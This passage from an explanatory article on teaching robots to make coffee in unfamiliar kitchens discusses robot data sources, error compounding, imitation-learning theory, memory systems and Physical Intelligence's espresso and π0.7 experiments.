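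He doesn't expect to wait that long. He uses the number to answer people who think that data will soon do for robots what it did for chatbots. The Robot Report gives as examples Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who expect humanoid surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years.

The calculation depends on three doubtful assumptions. The first is that an hour of robot data is as useful as an hour of reading, but nobody knows how the two compare. A second of reading covers about four words, while a second of robot data contains dozens of commands and images from several cameras, most of them nearly identical to the ones before. The second is that a robot has to learn everything from robot data, although a VLA starts from a model that has already learned from the internet. The third is that people will keep collecting data at the same rate.

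*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a Substack post, challenges this last assumption. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of data in a year to train its first model, which is close to Goldberg's one year of data, but larger fleets and simulation could produce data much faster. If 10,000 robots recorded for 16 hours a day, they would reach 100,000 years of data in about 15 years. That would be extremely expensive but not impossible.

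The gap is a poor basis for a forecast, but it is good evidence that robot data was very scarce in 2025. It also draws attention to the kinds of data that companies can collect faster.

### Where robot data can come from

Teleoperation gives the most directly useful data because the data comes from the robot itself. Collecting it is slow, since every hour of data takes an hour of work by a robot and a skilled operator. Figure used only about 500 hours for the first Helix. The company saved some work by using a vision-language model to generate, for each clip, the instruction that might have led to it.

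Hand-held grippers let people collect training data without a robot. A person does the task while holding a gripper like the robot's, usually with a camera attached. The device is far easier to take into ordinary kitchens than a two-armed robot, and Ai and colleagues note that the data can be used for several types of robot. However, a person can reach around a tap in ways that a robot's arm might not be able to, and the recording includes forces only if the gripper has sensors to measure them.

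Simulation is easy to scale up once engineers have built the virtual world. Figure trained the lowest layer of Helix 02, which handles balance, entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 virtual environments running in parallel. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips, but considers it notoriously unreliable for manipulation because contact is hard to model.

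Video of people is the most plentiful source of training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video. But recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is very difficult, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Liu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by training a network to compress the change between two moments into 32 numbers, which they call a latent action. The network works on both videos of people and recordings of robots, so both can train the same policy. The policy then learns from the robot recordings which motor commands produce each change.

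The last source, which Goldberg favours, is the robot's own experience. He recommends combining learned policies with conventional engineering so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while they do it. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. This is far more than the teleoperation dataset in his calculation, but it covers only parcel sorting. Data from a robot that made coffee in thousands of homes would be much more relevant, but someone would first have to build a robot good enough that thousands of households would accept it.

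Experience also includes failures. When Physical Intelligence trained a version of π0.7 without the recordings of earlier models' test runs, that version completed fewer tasks per hour than the version trained with them in all four groups of tasks the company compared.

| Source | Main cost | Scale so far | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and a skilled operator for every hour | 500 hours for the first Helix; about 10,000 for Physical Intelligence's first model | Variety of places; touch, unless the robot has sensors |
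| Hand-held grippers | A person and a device, but no robot | Not given | The robot's joints and reach; usually force |
| Simulation | Computing, and building the scenes | Over 200,000 parallel environments for Helix 02's balance layer | Accurate friction and contact |
| Human video | Paying contributors, checking and labelling | About 35,000 years on YouTube | Force, motor commands, precise finger positions |
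| Robot's own experience | Robots good enough to put to work | 22 years of data from sorting parcels | Variety beyond the current job |

### Figure's Index dataset

Figure is now collecting human video much faster than anyone has collected robot data. Its *Introducing Index* describes a phone app that pays people to record themselves cooking, cleaning or working. After four months, people in 108 countries had downloaded it about 264,000 times and uploaded over 16 million videos. Figure had paid them $15 million, or roughly 94 cents per video.

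The announcement puts the inflow at 30 minutes of video every second. By September 2026, 华尔街见闻 was reporting about 35 minutes. The newer figure comes to

35 minutes × 86,400 seconds = 3,024,000 minutes = 50,400 hours a day

or about 5.75 years of video every day. At that rate Figure would upload Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 48 years. If it achieved the hundredfold increase it is aiming for, it would need less than six months.

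The volume is plausible, since at the earlier rate each of the app's 44,000 weekly users would have to upload about an hour a day on average. But these are hours before filtering. Figure rejects poor recordings, checks for fraud, discards segments too similar to ones it already has, and rebalances the rest across tasks. It doesn't say how much is left.

Variety in the data matters too. Figure counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours, or between eight and nine hours per environment on average. For a coffee robot, that variety is probably much better than 1,000 hours in one kitchen. But even if Index closed Goldberg's gap in hours, it could still leave the shortage of touch data that Brooks complains about.

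### What happens when the data grows

Experiments suggest that robot models learn more from new places and objects than from repetition. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* summarizes research by Fanqi Lin and colleagues, who trained policies on more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested them in 15,000 robot runs. Performance improved roughly as a power law as they added environments and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same setting eventually helped little.

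In a power law, multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor multiplies the error by another fixed factor. If four times as many kitchens halved the failure rate, for instance, cutting it from 20% to 5% would take 16 times as many. More data keeps helping, but each further improvement takes more data than the last. Lin and colleagues tested a limited range of manipulation tasks, so we don't know whether the same curve would hold for a whole job such as making coffee.

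Ai and colleagues separated the effect of data variety from that of quantity in a different way. They trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data left, but the version without the most varied data did considerably worse than the other on short tasks that neither had been deliberately trained to do.

More data can also hurt performance if its quality is mixed. The same researchers graded their demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the full set. When the prompt included the grades, performance kept improving as the dataset grew. Without the grades, adding the worse demonstrations could make the model worse. This suggests that large collections of mixed quality can be useful, but somebody has to grade the demonstrations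 first.

When Liu and colleagues increased the data in the middle stage of training from 5,000 to 20,000 hours, the average success rate rose from 57.6% to 81.9%, so the failure rate fell from 42.4% to 18.1%. If the failure rate followed a power law through those two points, cutting it to 1% would take about 2.2 million hours. Two points can't establish a power law, and the real trend may well not follow one, but the example shows why companies want so much data. At its reported rate, Index receives that many hours in about six weeks, although an hour of raw phone video is probably less useful than an hour of the mixture that Liu and colleagues used.

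### Learning from people on video

Whether Index is useful depends on how much a robot can learn from watching people. Walking is the easier case because the robot doesn't have to touch anything. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that Helix learned to navigate cluttered rooms on commands such as "go to the fridge" from first-person video of people, without any robot demonstrations. That could help a robot find the kitchen.

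In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0.5 on related robot data and recordings from cameras that people wore, treating the people's hand positions as if they were another robot's movements. The researchers then tested the robot's manipulation in four situations that only the human recordings had covered. Adding those recordings roughly doubled average performance compared with fine-tuning on robot data alone.

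Human video helped more when the model's earlier training was more varied. The researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with models trained on different shares of the company's robot data, from none to all of it, and finally added data from other types of robot. Models with little robot training represented human and robot scenes very differently internally. In models with more varied training, these representations overlapped much more. So robot data may make human video more useful, but human video probably can't replace it entirely.

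In one test the robot had to sort eggs by colour into different cartons. The robot data already included putting eggs into cartons, and the human recordings added the rule about colours. In another test, people showed which items belonged in which containers on a dresser. Both tests changed where the robot should put objects much more than how it should handle them.

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports a larger effect for Index. In Figure's own tests in unfamiliar homes, the success rate was 56% after training on the dataset and 9% without it. The tasks were tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, which need little of the precise force control required for a tight lid or a portafilter. Video from thousands of kitchens could still be very useful for teaching a coffee robot where to look for things, such as pods in the drawer under the machine.

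## How small errors add up over a long task

A coffee robot that rarely fails at any one step can still fail often at the whole job. If each of the twelve steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the robot completes all of them with probability

*P* = *p*¹²

If making coffee takes 12 independent steps that must all succeed, a robot that is 95% reliable at each step will complete the task only 54% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the task 89% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time overall, it would need to be about 99.92% reliable at each step, or fail once in roughly 1,200 steps.

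### What a second try is worth

This calculation assumes that any failure ends the job, but robots can often try again. Suppose the robot gets one retry per step, notices and can undo 80% of its failures, and is as likely to succeed the second time as the first. Each step then succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.8 × *p*

For *p* = 0.95 this is 0.988, and the whole job succeeds about 87% of the time.

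| Success per attempt at a step | Whole job, no retries | Whole job, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 71% |
| 95% | 54% | 87% |
| 99% | 89% | 98% |
| 99.92% | 99% | 99.8% |

If each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time, allowing unlimited retries instead of one per step raises the robot's chance of finishing the whole job only from 87% to 88%, because it still can't recover from a fifth of its failures. Making failures less harmful helps more. If the robot could recover from 95% of them instead of 80%, a single retry per step would raise that chance to 94%.

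A robot can usually recover from a missed grasp, because the mug is still on the counter and the robot can reach for it again. If it knocks the mug onto a tiled floor, retrying won't help. Many failures are somewhere in between. A robot can turn a pod around before the machine pierces it, but afterwards it needs a new pod. If it forgets the cup and brews onto the counter, cleaning up may be harder than any of the twelve steps. A robot also can't retry a step if it doesn't notice that it failed.

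### When the steps affect each other

Treating the steps as independent can make the estimate too low or too high. It is too low when failures have a common cause. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99% of steps in bright, tidy kitchens and 91% in dark, cluttered ones, and there are equally many of each. The average is still 95% per step, but the robot completes the job in about 60% of kitchens instead of 54%, because failures are concentrated in the difficult ones.

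The estimate is too high when a step can count as a success but make a later one harder. A robot might take a mug from the cupboard and put it down with its handle against the wall. Step 5 would count as a success, but steps 8 and 12 would be harder. If engineers measured 95% for each step from a tidy starting position, and untidy starting positions reduced the average to 93%, the whole job would succeed only 42% of the time. Multiplying the rates is exactly right, even if the steps aren't independent, when each step's rate comes from full runs in which all the earlier steps succeeded.

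### Mistakes that the demonstrations don't cover

Robots trained by imitation are especially prone to this second problem. A skilled operator filling a water tank nearly always holds the jug directly over the opening, so the recordings contain few images of a jug 2 cm to one side. If the robot drifts there, it has little training for what it sees, so its next movement is likely to be worse and can take it even further from the demonstrations. Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the situations a policy encounters in use differ from those in its training data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a misaligned grasp as an example and warns that a policy can copy its demonstrations with very little error and still fail at the task.

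*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) demonstrates this effect in two video games. In a racing game, a policy learned to steer a kart by copying a person. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off. More laps of demonstrations didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were very similar and taught the policy little about recovering from its mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained the same way often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied always jumped well before reaching them, so the policy never learned what to do when touching one.

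### The T² bound and DAgger

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a task, and let *ε* be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over the situations in which the expert would find itself. If each decision can cost at most 1, then

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + *T*²*ε*

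The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more opportunities for a first mistake, and each first mistake can spoil more of the decisions that follow. If the policy makes its first mistake at decision *t*, it may get everything wrong from there to the end, making up to *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes. With a constant *ε*, these possibilities add up to about *T*²*ε*/2. The bound is twice as large because it allows for mistakes that are concentrated near the beginning. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the bound. For some artificial tasks, the number of mistakes does grow this fast.

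*T* is the number of decisions the policy makes, which is far more than twelve. A robot that makes a new decision every half second for five minutes makes 600. If *ε* is 0.0001, the bound allows up to 36 bad decisions on average, while a policy that always stayed in familiar situations would average only 0.06.

Ross and colleagues designed a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to prevent this growth. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it run. An expert then labels the situations the policy reached with the actions the expert would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the old ones, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. After 15 rounds, the kart in the racing game stopped falling off the track.

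With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + *uTε* + a constant

Here *ε* is the error of the best available policy on the situations collected during training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few decisions, as after a missed grasp, DAgger can teach the robot to recover too, *u* stays small, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If a mistake ruins the rest of the task, as breaking the only cup would, DAgger can't teach the robot to recover, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before.

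The guarantee also requires that the number of rounds grow roughly with *uT*, that the training loss be convex, which it generally isn't with deep networks, and that some policy can do well on all the collected data. Each round takes an expert's time. Reinforcement learning, which has taught a robot to make espresso, is another way to train on the situations the robot itself reaches.

### What newer theory changes

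The *T*² bound is too pessimistic for some kinds of copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving a low probability to what the expert did. They assume the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, a single policy covers the whole task, and the available policies include one identical to the expert. Under these assumptions, plain copying's shortfall in reward compared with the expert grows at most in proportion to *T*. If the total reward is fixed, such as one point for a finished cup of coffee, the shortfall needn't grow with *T* at all. Without further assumptions, corrections like DAgger's can't improve on this. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copying got no worse as the task became longer.

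Corrections can still help a coffee robot. Human demonstrators don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues themselves expect corrections to help in practice in ways that current theory misses.

Unlike a chess policy, which can choose exactly the same move as an expert, a robot policy will practically never output exactly the same joint angle, so there is nearly always a small error that can grow. If every decision multiplied the existing error by 1.1, an error of 1 mm would become almost 12 cm after 50 decisions. If every decision instead shrank the existing error by 10% and added a new error of 1 mm, the total would never exceed 1 cm.

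Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially even when disturbances would die out by themselves. In the cases they construct, the demonstrations fit two different physical systems, and a correction that steadies one destabilizes the other. A smooth, deterministic policy that considers only the present state can then have an exponentially larger error in use than in training. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that making coffee is one of them. The result also has exceptions that matter for today's robots, including policies that output chunks of actions, policies that generate movements from random noise, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

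*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) offers practical advice based on two of these exceptions. The researchers show that sufficiently long chunks of actions prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system settles down by itself, as a robot arm with a spring-like controller usually does. The controller steadies the hand, but not a mug that is already tipping over. For less stable systems, they recommend adding random disturbances while the expert demonstrates the task, so that the recordings include corrections. In theory, this makes repeated rounds with an expert unnecessary.

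Chunks may work because they make the robot act on older images. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) argue that an older image helps because the robot had drifted less when the camera took it. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the more common argument, that a robot using longer chunks makes fewer decisions and so has fewer opportunities for errors to build up. Lazzati and colleagues tested that argument by training policies that make a new decision at every time step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated household tasks, policies that used the current image succeeded 68.9% of the time, policies with chunks 89.2%, and the delayed policies 94.0%. The delayed policies made just as many decisions as those that used the current image, so making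 fewer decisions can't be the main explanation.

Delay alone wasn't enough on a harder simulated task, hanging up a tool, where the three success rates were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the last figure to 71.8%, which suggests that chunks also help by combining predictions from images of different ages.

### Why one image is not enough

In one of the 90 tasks, the robot had to open a drawer. The human demonstrators paused for several time steps after reaching the handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. The image hardly changed during the pause, so a policy that received only the current image couldn't determine how long the robot had been waiting or when it should pull.

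At many points in making coffee, a robot needs to remember what it has already done. If the water tank is opaque, the machine looks the same before and after the robot fills it, so a robot that relies on the present image may fill the tank twice or not at all. *RoboCasa-Mem* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as needing memory if two different histories can lead to the same view but require different actions. By this definition, a short task such as choosing the cup that already has sugar in it may need memory, and a long task may not.

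Giving the policy all its past images slows it down and often makes it perform worse. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the policy needs far more data to learn what to do in each. It may also learn to repeat its previous actions instead of responding to what it sees.

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a system called MEM that keeps two much smaller records. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) describe how they added it to π0.6, the predecessor to π0.7. The first is a short video memory, which initially holds six images taken one second apart and can cover up to 54 seconds after further training. The second is a written summary of what the robot has done so far. The higher-level policy rewrites this summary as the robot works and drops details it no longer needs, so three notes about bowls of different colours might become one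 note that three bowls are in the cabinet.

The summary works better than a full list of past instructions, again because of distribution shift. In a human demonstration, an instruction such as "pick up bowl" usually appears once. A robot that keeps missing the bowl adds the instruction repeatedly, and its list soon looks unlike any in its training data. The summary stays the same until the robot has picked up the bowl.

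The company tested MEM on jobs that required up to fifteen minutes of memory. In one, the robot had to collect the ingredients and cookware for a recipe and remember to close the cupboards afterwards. It trained on 42 recipes, and the company tested it on five of them, ten times each, in kitchens and with objects that were new to it. The robot did considerably better with both kinds of memory than with one or neither. On some shorter tasks, π0.6 without memory did no better than chance. It found an object hidden in one of four drawers 25% of the time, and it was right half the time about whether to add another scoop of coffee to a grinder.

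Memory also affects the calculation about retries, which assumed that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Torne and colleagues tested robots with chopsticks on a table of unfamiliar height and with fridges whose doors could open either way. The policy without memory tended to repeat the attempt that had just failed. If retries succeed only half the time, the coffee robot with a 95% success rate per step finishes 69% of its jobs instead of 87%. If retries always fail, it finishes only 54%. To teach the robot with memory to change its approach, the researchers had people step in after a failure and show a better one. They kept the failed attempt in the robot's memory during training. The policy without memory trained on the same corrections but improved much less.

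### How far memory helps in RoboCasa-Mem

*RoboCasa-Mem* tests memory separately from the length of a task. Each of its nine simulated household tasks includes at least one decision that the robot can't make from the current image. Chen and colleagues provided 200 program-generated demonstrations per task and tested each policy in 50 new scenes. In their own system, HMAP, a planner stores notes on objects and unfinished jobs and passes instructions to a controller based on π0.5. The controller also receives information about the scene's three-dimensional shape.

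| Task | What the robot must remember | Success, π0.5 | Success, HMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutBackCup | Where the cup stood before cleaning | 68% | 70% |
| SweetCup | Which coffee has sugar in it | 4% | 10% |
| TempReport | Whether it dispensed hot or cold water | 22% | 86% |
| CanRecall | Which cabinet holds which can | 0% | 0% |
| MilkMatch | The colour of the tray each carton came from | 12% | 16% |
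| DrawerSearch | How many drawers it has checked | 12% | 8% |
| SugarCount | How many sugar cubes it has added | 28% | 28% |
| HeatAndInspect | To turn off the stove | 0% | 0% |
| FillAndRetrieve | To turn off the tap | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 16.2% | 24.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from TempReport. Without it, the averages are 15.5% and 16.5%. The difference on SweetCup is three runs out of 50. These low scores depend on more than memory, since a robot can remember the right cup and then drop it.

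No policy completed either of the last two tasks, in which the robot has to leave something running, do another job elsewhere and come back. A coffee robot might do this by looking for a cup while the tank fills. HMAP often completed parts of these tasks, so Chen and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is in switching between jobs as well as remembering them. *RMBench* (2026), another simulated test with nine memory tasks, points to a similar weakness. The main bottleneck there was detecting when a subtask had ended, more than how the policy stored its memories. A good record of its earlier steps won't much help a robot that can't tell whether it has finished filling the tank.

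*RoboCasa-Mem* also includes one experiment with a physical robot. The robot took an object from a coloured container, turned round, and had to put it in a container of the same colour while the first was out of view. π0.5 picked up the object and put it in a container in all ten trials, but chose the wrong container in eight. HMAP chose correctly in eight of its ten trials. Ten trials per model are too few to measure success rates precisely.

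## Demonstrations: what coffee-making robots have shown

Since 2024, several robots that use modern AI models have made coffee in public demonstrations. The best documented one succeeds at making espresso more than 90% of the time, but it uses an espresso machine that its developers chose and trained it on. None of these robots has had to find the coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### From pods to espresso

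In January 2024 Figure released a video of its first humanoid, Figure 01, making coffee with a Keurig pod machine. The robot put a pod in the machine, closed the lid and pressed the button, so it did little more than steps 7 and 9 of the twelve. Figure said the robot had learned this from about ten hours of human demonstrations. The video drew attention because a neural network turned camera images directly into movements, but it showed only one success, on a machine the robot had been trained on.

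Other researchers used language models to plan the job. In *ROS-LLM* (2024), a robot received the request "can you make me a coffee" and a written description of the steps, which an open-source language model with 7 billion parameters turned into a sequence of actions. The experiment succeeded, which shows that the approach can work but not how often. A person still did part of the planning by writing the steps, and nobody could do that for an unfamiliar kitchen without knowing what kind of coffee machine is there.

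ELLMER, a system from the University of Edinburgh, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, it combines GPT-4 with a memory from which it retrieves relevant information, so the robot can change its plan when conditions change. *Enabling robots to follow abstract instructions and complete complex dynamic tasks* (2024), which appears to describe an earlier version of the same work, used a Kinova arm with seven joints and combined force sensing with cameras. Force sensing helps the robot get the ratio of water to coffee right, because a jug becomes about 1 N lighter for every 100 ml the robot pours. ELLMER's main contribution was combining flexible planning with force control. It wasn't a test of whether a robot could enter an unfamiliar home.

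In November 2025 the American start-up Sunday introduced Memo, a wheeled home robot, and showed it making espresso in a film. This is much harder than inserting a pod, because the robot has to press down the ground coffee and lock a portafilter into the machine. The film shows that Memo did this at least once. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, mentions Sunday's claim that its robot can work in houses it has never seen. But the claim appears there in connection with handling cutlery, so it is little evidence that Memo could use an unfamiliar espresso machine.

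### The espresso task at Physical Intelligence

Physical Intelligence has published far more detail about its espresso robot. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the company's π0.6 model improved with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the results of its own attempts. The robot has two arms with six joints each, simple two-fingered grippers and three cameras. It stays in one place, next to a grinder and a commercial espresso machine.

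To make a double espresso, the robot picks up the portafilter, takes it to the grinder, grinds beans into it and tamps the coffee. It then locks the portafilter into the machine, brings a cup, extracts the full shot and serves it. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot finishes within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee. The same policy can make lattes and iced Americanos and wipe the machine with a towel, but the researchers measured its performance only on the double espresso.

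This demonstration covers some of the hardest physical contact in making coffee but very little of the searching, and the robot practised on the same equipment it used in the test.

The robot apparently does this without force sensors. Holson, who had set a series of household challenges for robots, recalls learning this on a visit to the company in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. He had expected spreading peanut butter and inserting a key to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras and more demonstrations. He now thinks he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers.

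This is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument that dexterity depends on touch. It is weaker evidence about how robots would perform in unfamiliar kitchens. A robot that practises on one espresso machine can learn roughly how far to turn the handle, but the right position might be different on another machine.

### How Recap works

The training method, Recap, is short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and many robots. The engineers fine-tune this model on demonstrations of making espresso to get a policy good enough to practise with.

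The robot then tries to make espresso repeatedly, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert watching, who takes over by teleoperation when something goes wrong. As in DAgger, these corrections give the robot examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Afterwards, people label each attempt as a success or a failure.

Corrections alone wouldn't be enough, because taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, experts vary in how well they correct it, and a correction doesn't teach the robot to do the rest of the job faster. Recap therefore also trains the robot on what it did by itself, including its failures.

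This requires knowing which parts of an attempt went well. A robot might handle the portafilter perfectly for two minutes and then knock over the cup, so labeling the whole attempt a failure doesn't show that those two minutes went well. The engineers train a second network, the value function, to estimate progress. It uses the images and the instruction to predict how many time steps remain until the robot finishes successfully. Failed attempts carry a large penalty, so the network learns to treat situations that often lead to failure as far from success.

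The next step is to calculate the advantage of each action, meaning how much better things went than the value function expected. In time steps, this is

advantage = predicted steps left before − predicted steps left after − steps taken

Recap compares predictions 50 steps apart, which is one second for this robot. Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 remaining steps just before the robot lifts the portafilter, and 2,900 one second later. The advantage is 3,000 − 2,900 − 50 = 50, because the robot has made two seconds of progress in one second. If the portafilter slips instead and the prediction rises to 3,400, the advantage is 3,000 − 3,400 − 50 = −450.

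The engineers then choose a threshold, usually so that about 40% of the robot's recent experience is above it. They add the words "Advantage: positive" to the training examples above the threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. Corrections by human experts always get the positive label, on the assumption that they are good. The engineers then train the policy on all the labeled examples. When the robot is working, its prompt includes "Advantage: positive".

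For example, suppose the robot held the portafilter level in 40% of its attempts and tilted it in 60%. The label was positive for 70% of the level attempts but only 20% of the tilted ones, so 28% of all attempts were level and positive, and 12% were tilted and positive. A policy that had learned these proportions perfectly and received the positive prompt would hold the portafilter level 28/(28 + 12) = 70% of the time, up from 40%, even though nobody had specified that level was better.

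The engineers can strengthen the effect without further training by using

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability with positive prompt ÷ old probability)^*β*

With *β* = 1, this gives the 70% above. With *β* = 2, the robot would hold the portafilter level about 89% of the time. Larger values can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues mostly rely on the threshold and keep *β* moderate.

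After each round of practice, the engineers retrain both networks on all the data for the task. They start from the original pre-trained versions instead of the latest ones, because small unwanted changes might otherwise build up over several rounds.

### Espresso before and after practice

For espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successful drinks per hour and cut the failure rate by about half, bringing the final success rate above 90%. Amin and colleagues measured these gains against the policy just before it started practising, when it had already learned from good demonstrations.

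Most of the increase in throughput probably came from speed. If the success rate rose from 80% to 90%, for example, the robot would make only 12.5% more successful drinks from the same number of attempts. To double its successful drinks per hour, it would also have to make nearly 80% more attempts per hour. Speed can affect the success rate too, because an attempt that takes more than 200 seconds counts as a failure.

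The company also ran the robot for 13 hours straight. That is enough time for at least 234 double espressos at the 200-second limit, if the robot never had to wait. Amin and colleagues don't report how many drinks the robot made or how often it failed, so the run is better evidence of stamina than of reliability.

Recap needs a lot of practice. The researchers collected 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds. For assembling cardboard boxes, they collected 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections in each round. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level. In a separate test, after two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. People had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

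This is reasonable for a café or factory, where the robot can use the same equipment thousands of times. It would be hard to repeat in each new home, where 600 attempts would take five months at four cups of coffee a day. The espresso experiment didn't test whether practice on many machines makes the robot better at using new ones. If it does, Recap would help much more with the coffee test.

### One model for every task

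π∗0.6 was a set of specialists, since the company trained a separate version for each task. Five months later, Ai and colleagues found that a single π0.7 model could make espresso about as well as the specialist, with no fine-tuning for espresso. It also matched the specialists at folding laundry and building boxes, and completed more of the difficult laundry and more boxes per hour than they did.

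Espresso scoring again required the robot to complete every step in order, with no partial credit. The robot had to dispense and tamp the coffee, lock the portafilter into the correct slot, extract the shot, put the cup on a saucer and move it to the right.

π0.7's training data included recordings of π∗0.6 practising the task, so it partly inherited the specialist's skill. The result is therefore not evidence that π0.7 could make espresso on any machine, but it does show that one model can hold many such skills at once. That is still important for a household robot, because owners won't want to load different software for coffee and laundry.

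π0.7 did manage a few things that the company hadn't deliberately collected robot data for. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker and wiped a pair of headphones, all without coaching. Ai and colleagues estimate that success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, but 60–80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

They also tested how well π0.7 followed instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions, such as putting things away, using furniture or wiping up a spill. π0.7 did considerably better than the company's two previous models. The score was the share of individual instructions it followed, not the share of whole sequences it completed. If its errors were independent, a robot that followed 90% of instructions would complete a sequence of six only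 about 53% of the time.

### The air fryer, with and without a coach

The most interesting test for an unfamiliar kitchen required the robot to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, which takes several steps. Physical Intelligence hadn't collected any robot demonstrations of this task.

When the prompt contained only the overall task, π0.7 made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person coached it with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Coaching also worked for emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. Earlier models did very poorly at all three tasks, largely because they didn't follow instructions well. Adding generated images of each subgoal improved π0.7's performance further.

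After the researchers trained the high-level policy on the coaches' instructions, the robot performed about as well without a coach as it had with one. They repeated this on five tasks, with similar results. In effect, people had taught the robot new jobs by talking to it, without having to teleoperate its arms.

Some press reports said better prompting raised π0.7's success with the air fryer from 5% to 95%. Neither figure appears in the text of the paper or the company's announcement. The paper compares π0.7 with older models when a person coaches them, and compares coaching with the trained high-level policy, but it doesn't compare a worse prompt with a better one. A 95% success rate would also be well above the 60–80% that Ai and colleagues give for unfamiliar tasks in general. The improvement might have happened in an informal test, but without the two prompts and the number of attempts,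 there is little reason to rely on it.

The task wasn't entirely new to the model either. In the announcement of π0.7, Ai and colleagues say they searched the training data for air fryers and found two episodes from a home in which a robot pushed the basket in or moved it, as well as recordings of a different robot in DROID, a public dataset. The model had probably also learned about air fryers from the web. None of these episodes looked much like the test, so π0.7 must have combined skills from several sources. But the researchers say the amount of data makes it hard to tell which tasks are really new.

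That uncertainty matters less in practice than for science, because a household only needs the robot to be able to use its air fryer, whether or not the robot has seen a similar one. The need for a coach matters more to a household. The coffee test lets the robot ask questions, so a householder might be able to talk it through the job, but only with instructions that the robot could follow. If the robot needed a new instruction every few seconds, helping it would also be tiring.

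### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

The company also tested whether π0.7 could transfer a skill to a different robot. It had collected its laundry data mostly on light arms, and none on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. π0.7 still folded shirts with them. People operating the light robot often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead used a vertical grip, which suited the heavier arms better.

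For comparison, ten people teleoperated the UR5e arms to do the same job. They were among the company's most experienced 2% of operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice across all its robots, but they had never folded a shirt with these arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

| | Average progress through the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
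| π0.7 with generated subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The similarity is impressive, but it doesn't show that the robot folds shirts as well as a person. The people were using an awkward machine for the first time, and they would probably have improved with practice. Thirty attempts are also too few to show that two success rates are equal. For instance, 24 successes out of 30 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 61% and 92%. (The operators' 80.6% can't be a simple share of 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%, so the researchers must have counted or averaged in some other way.)

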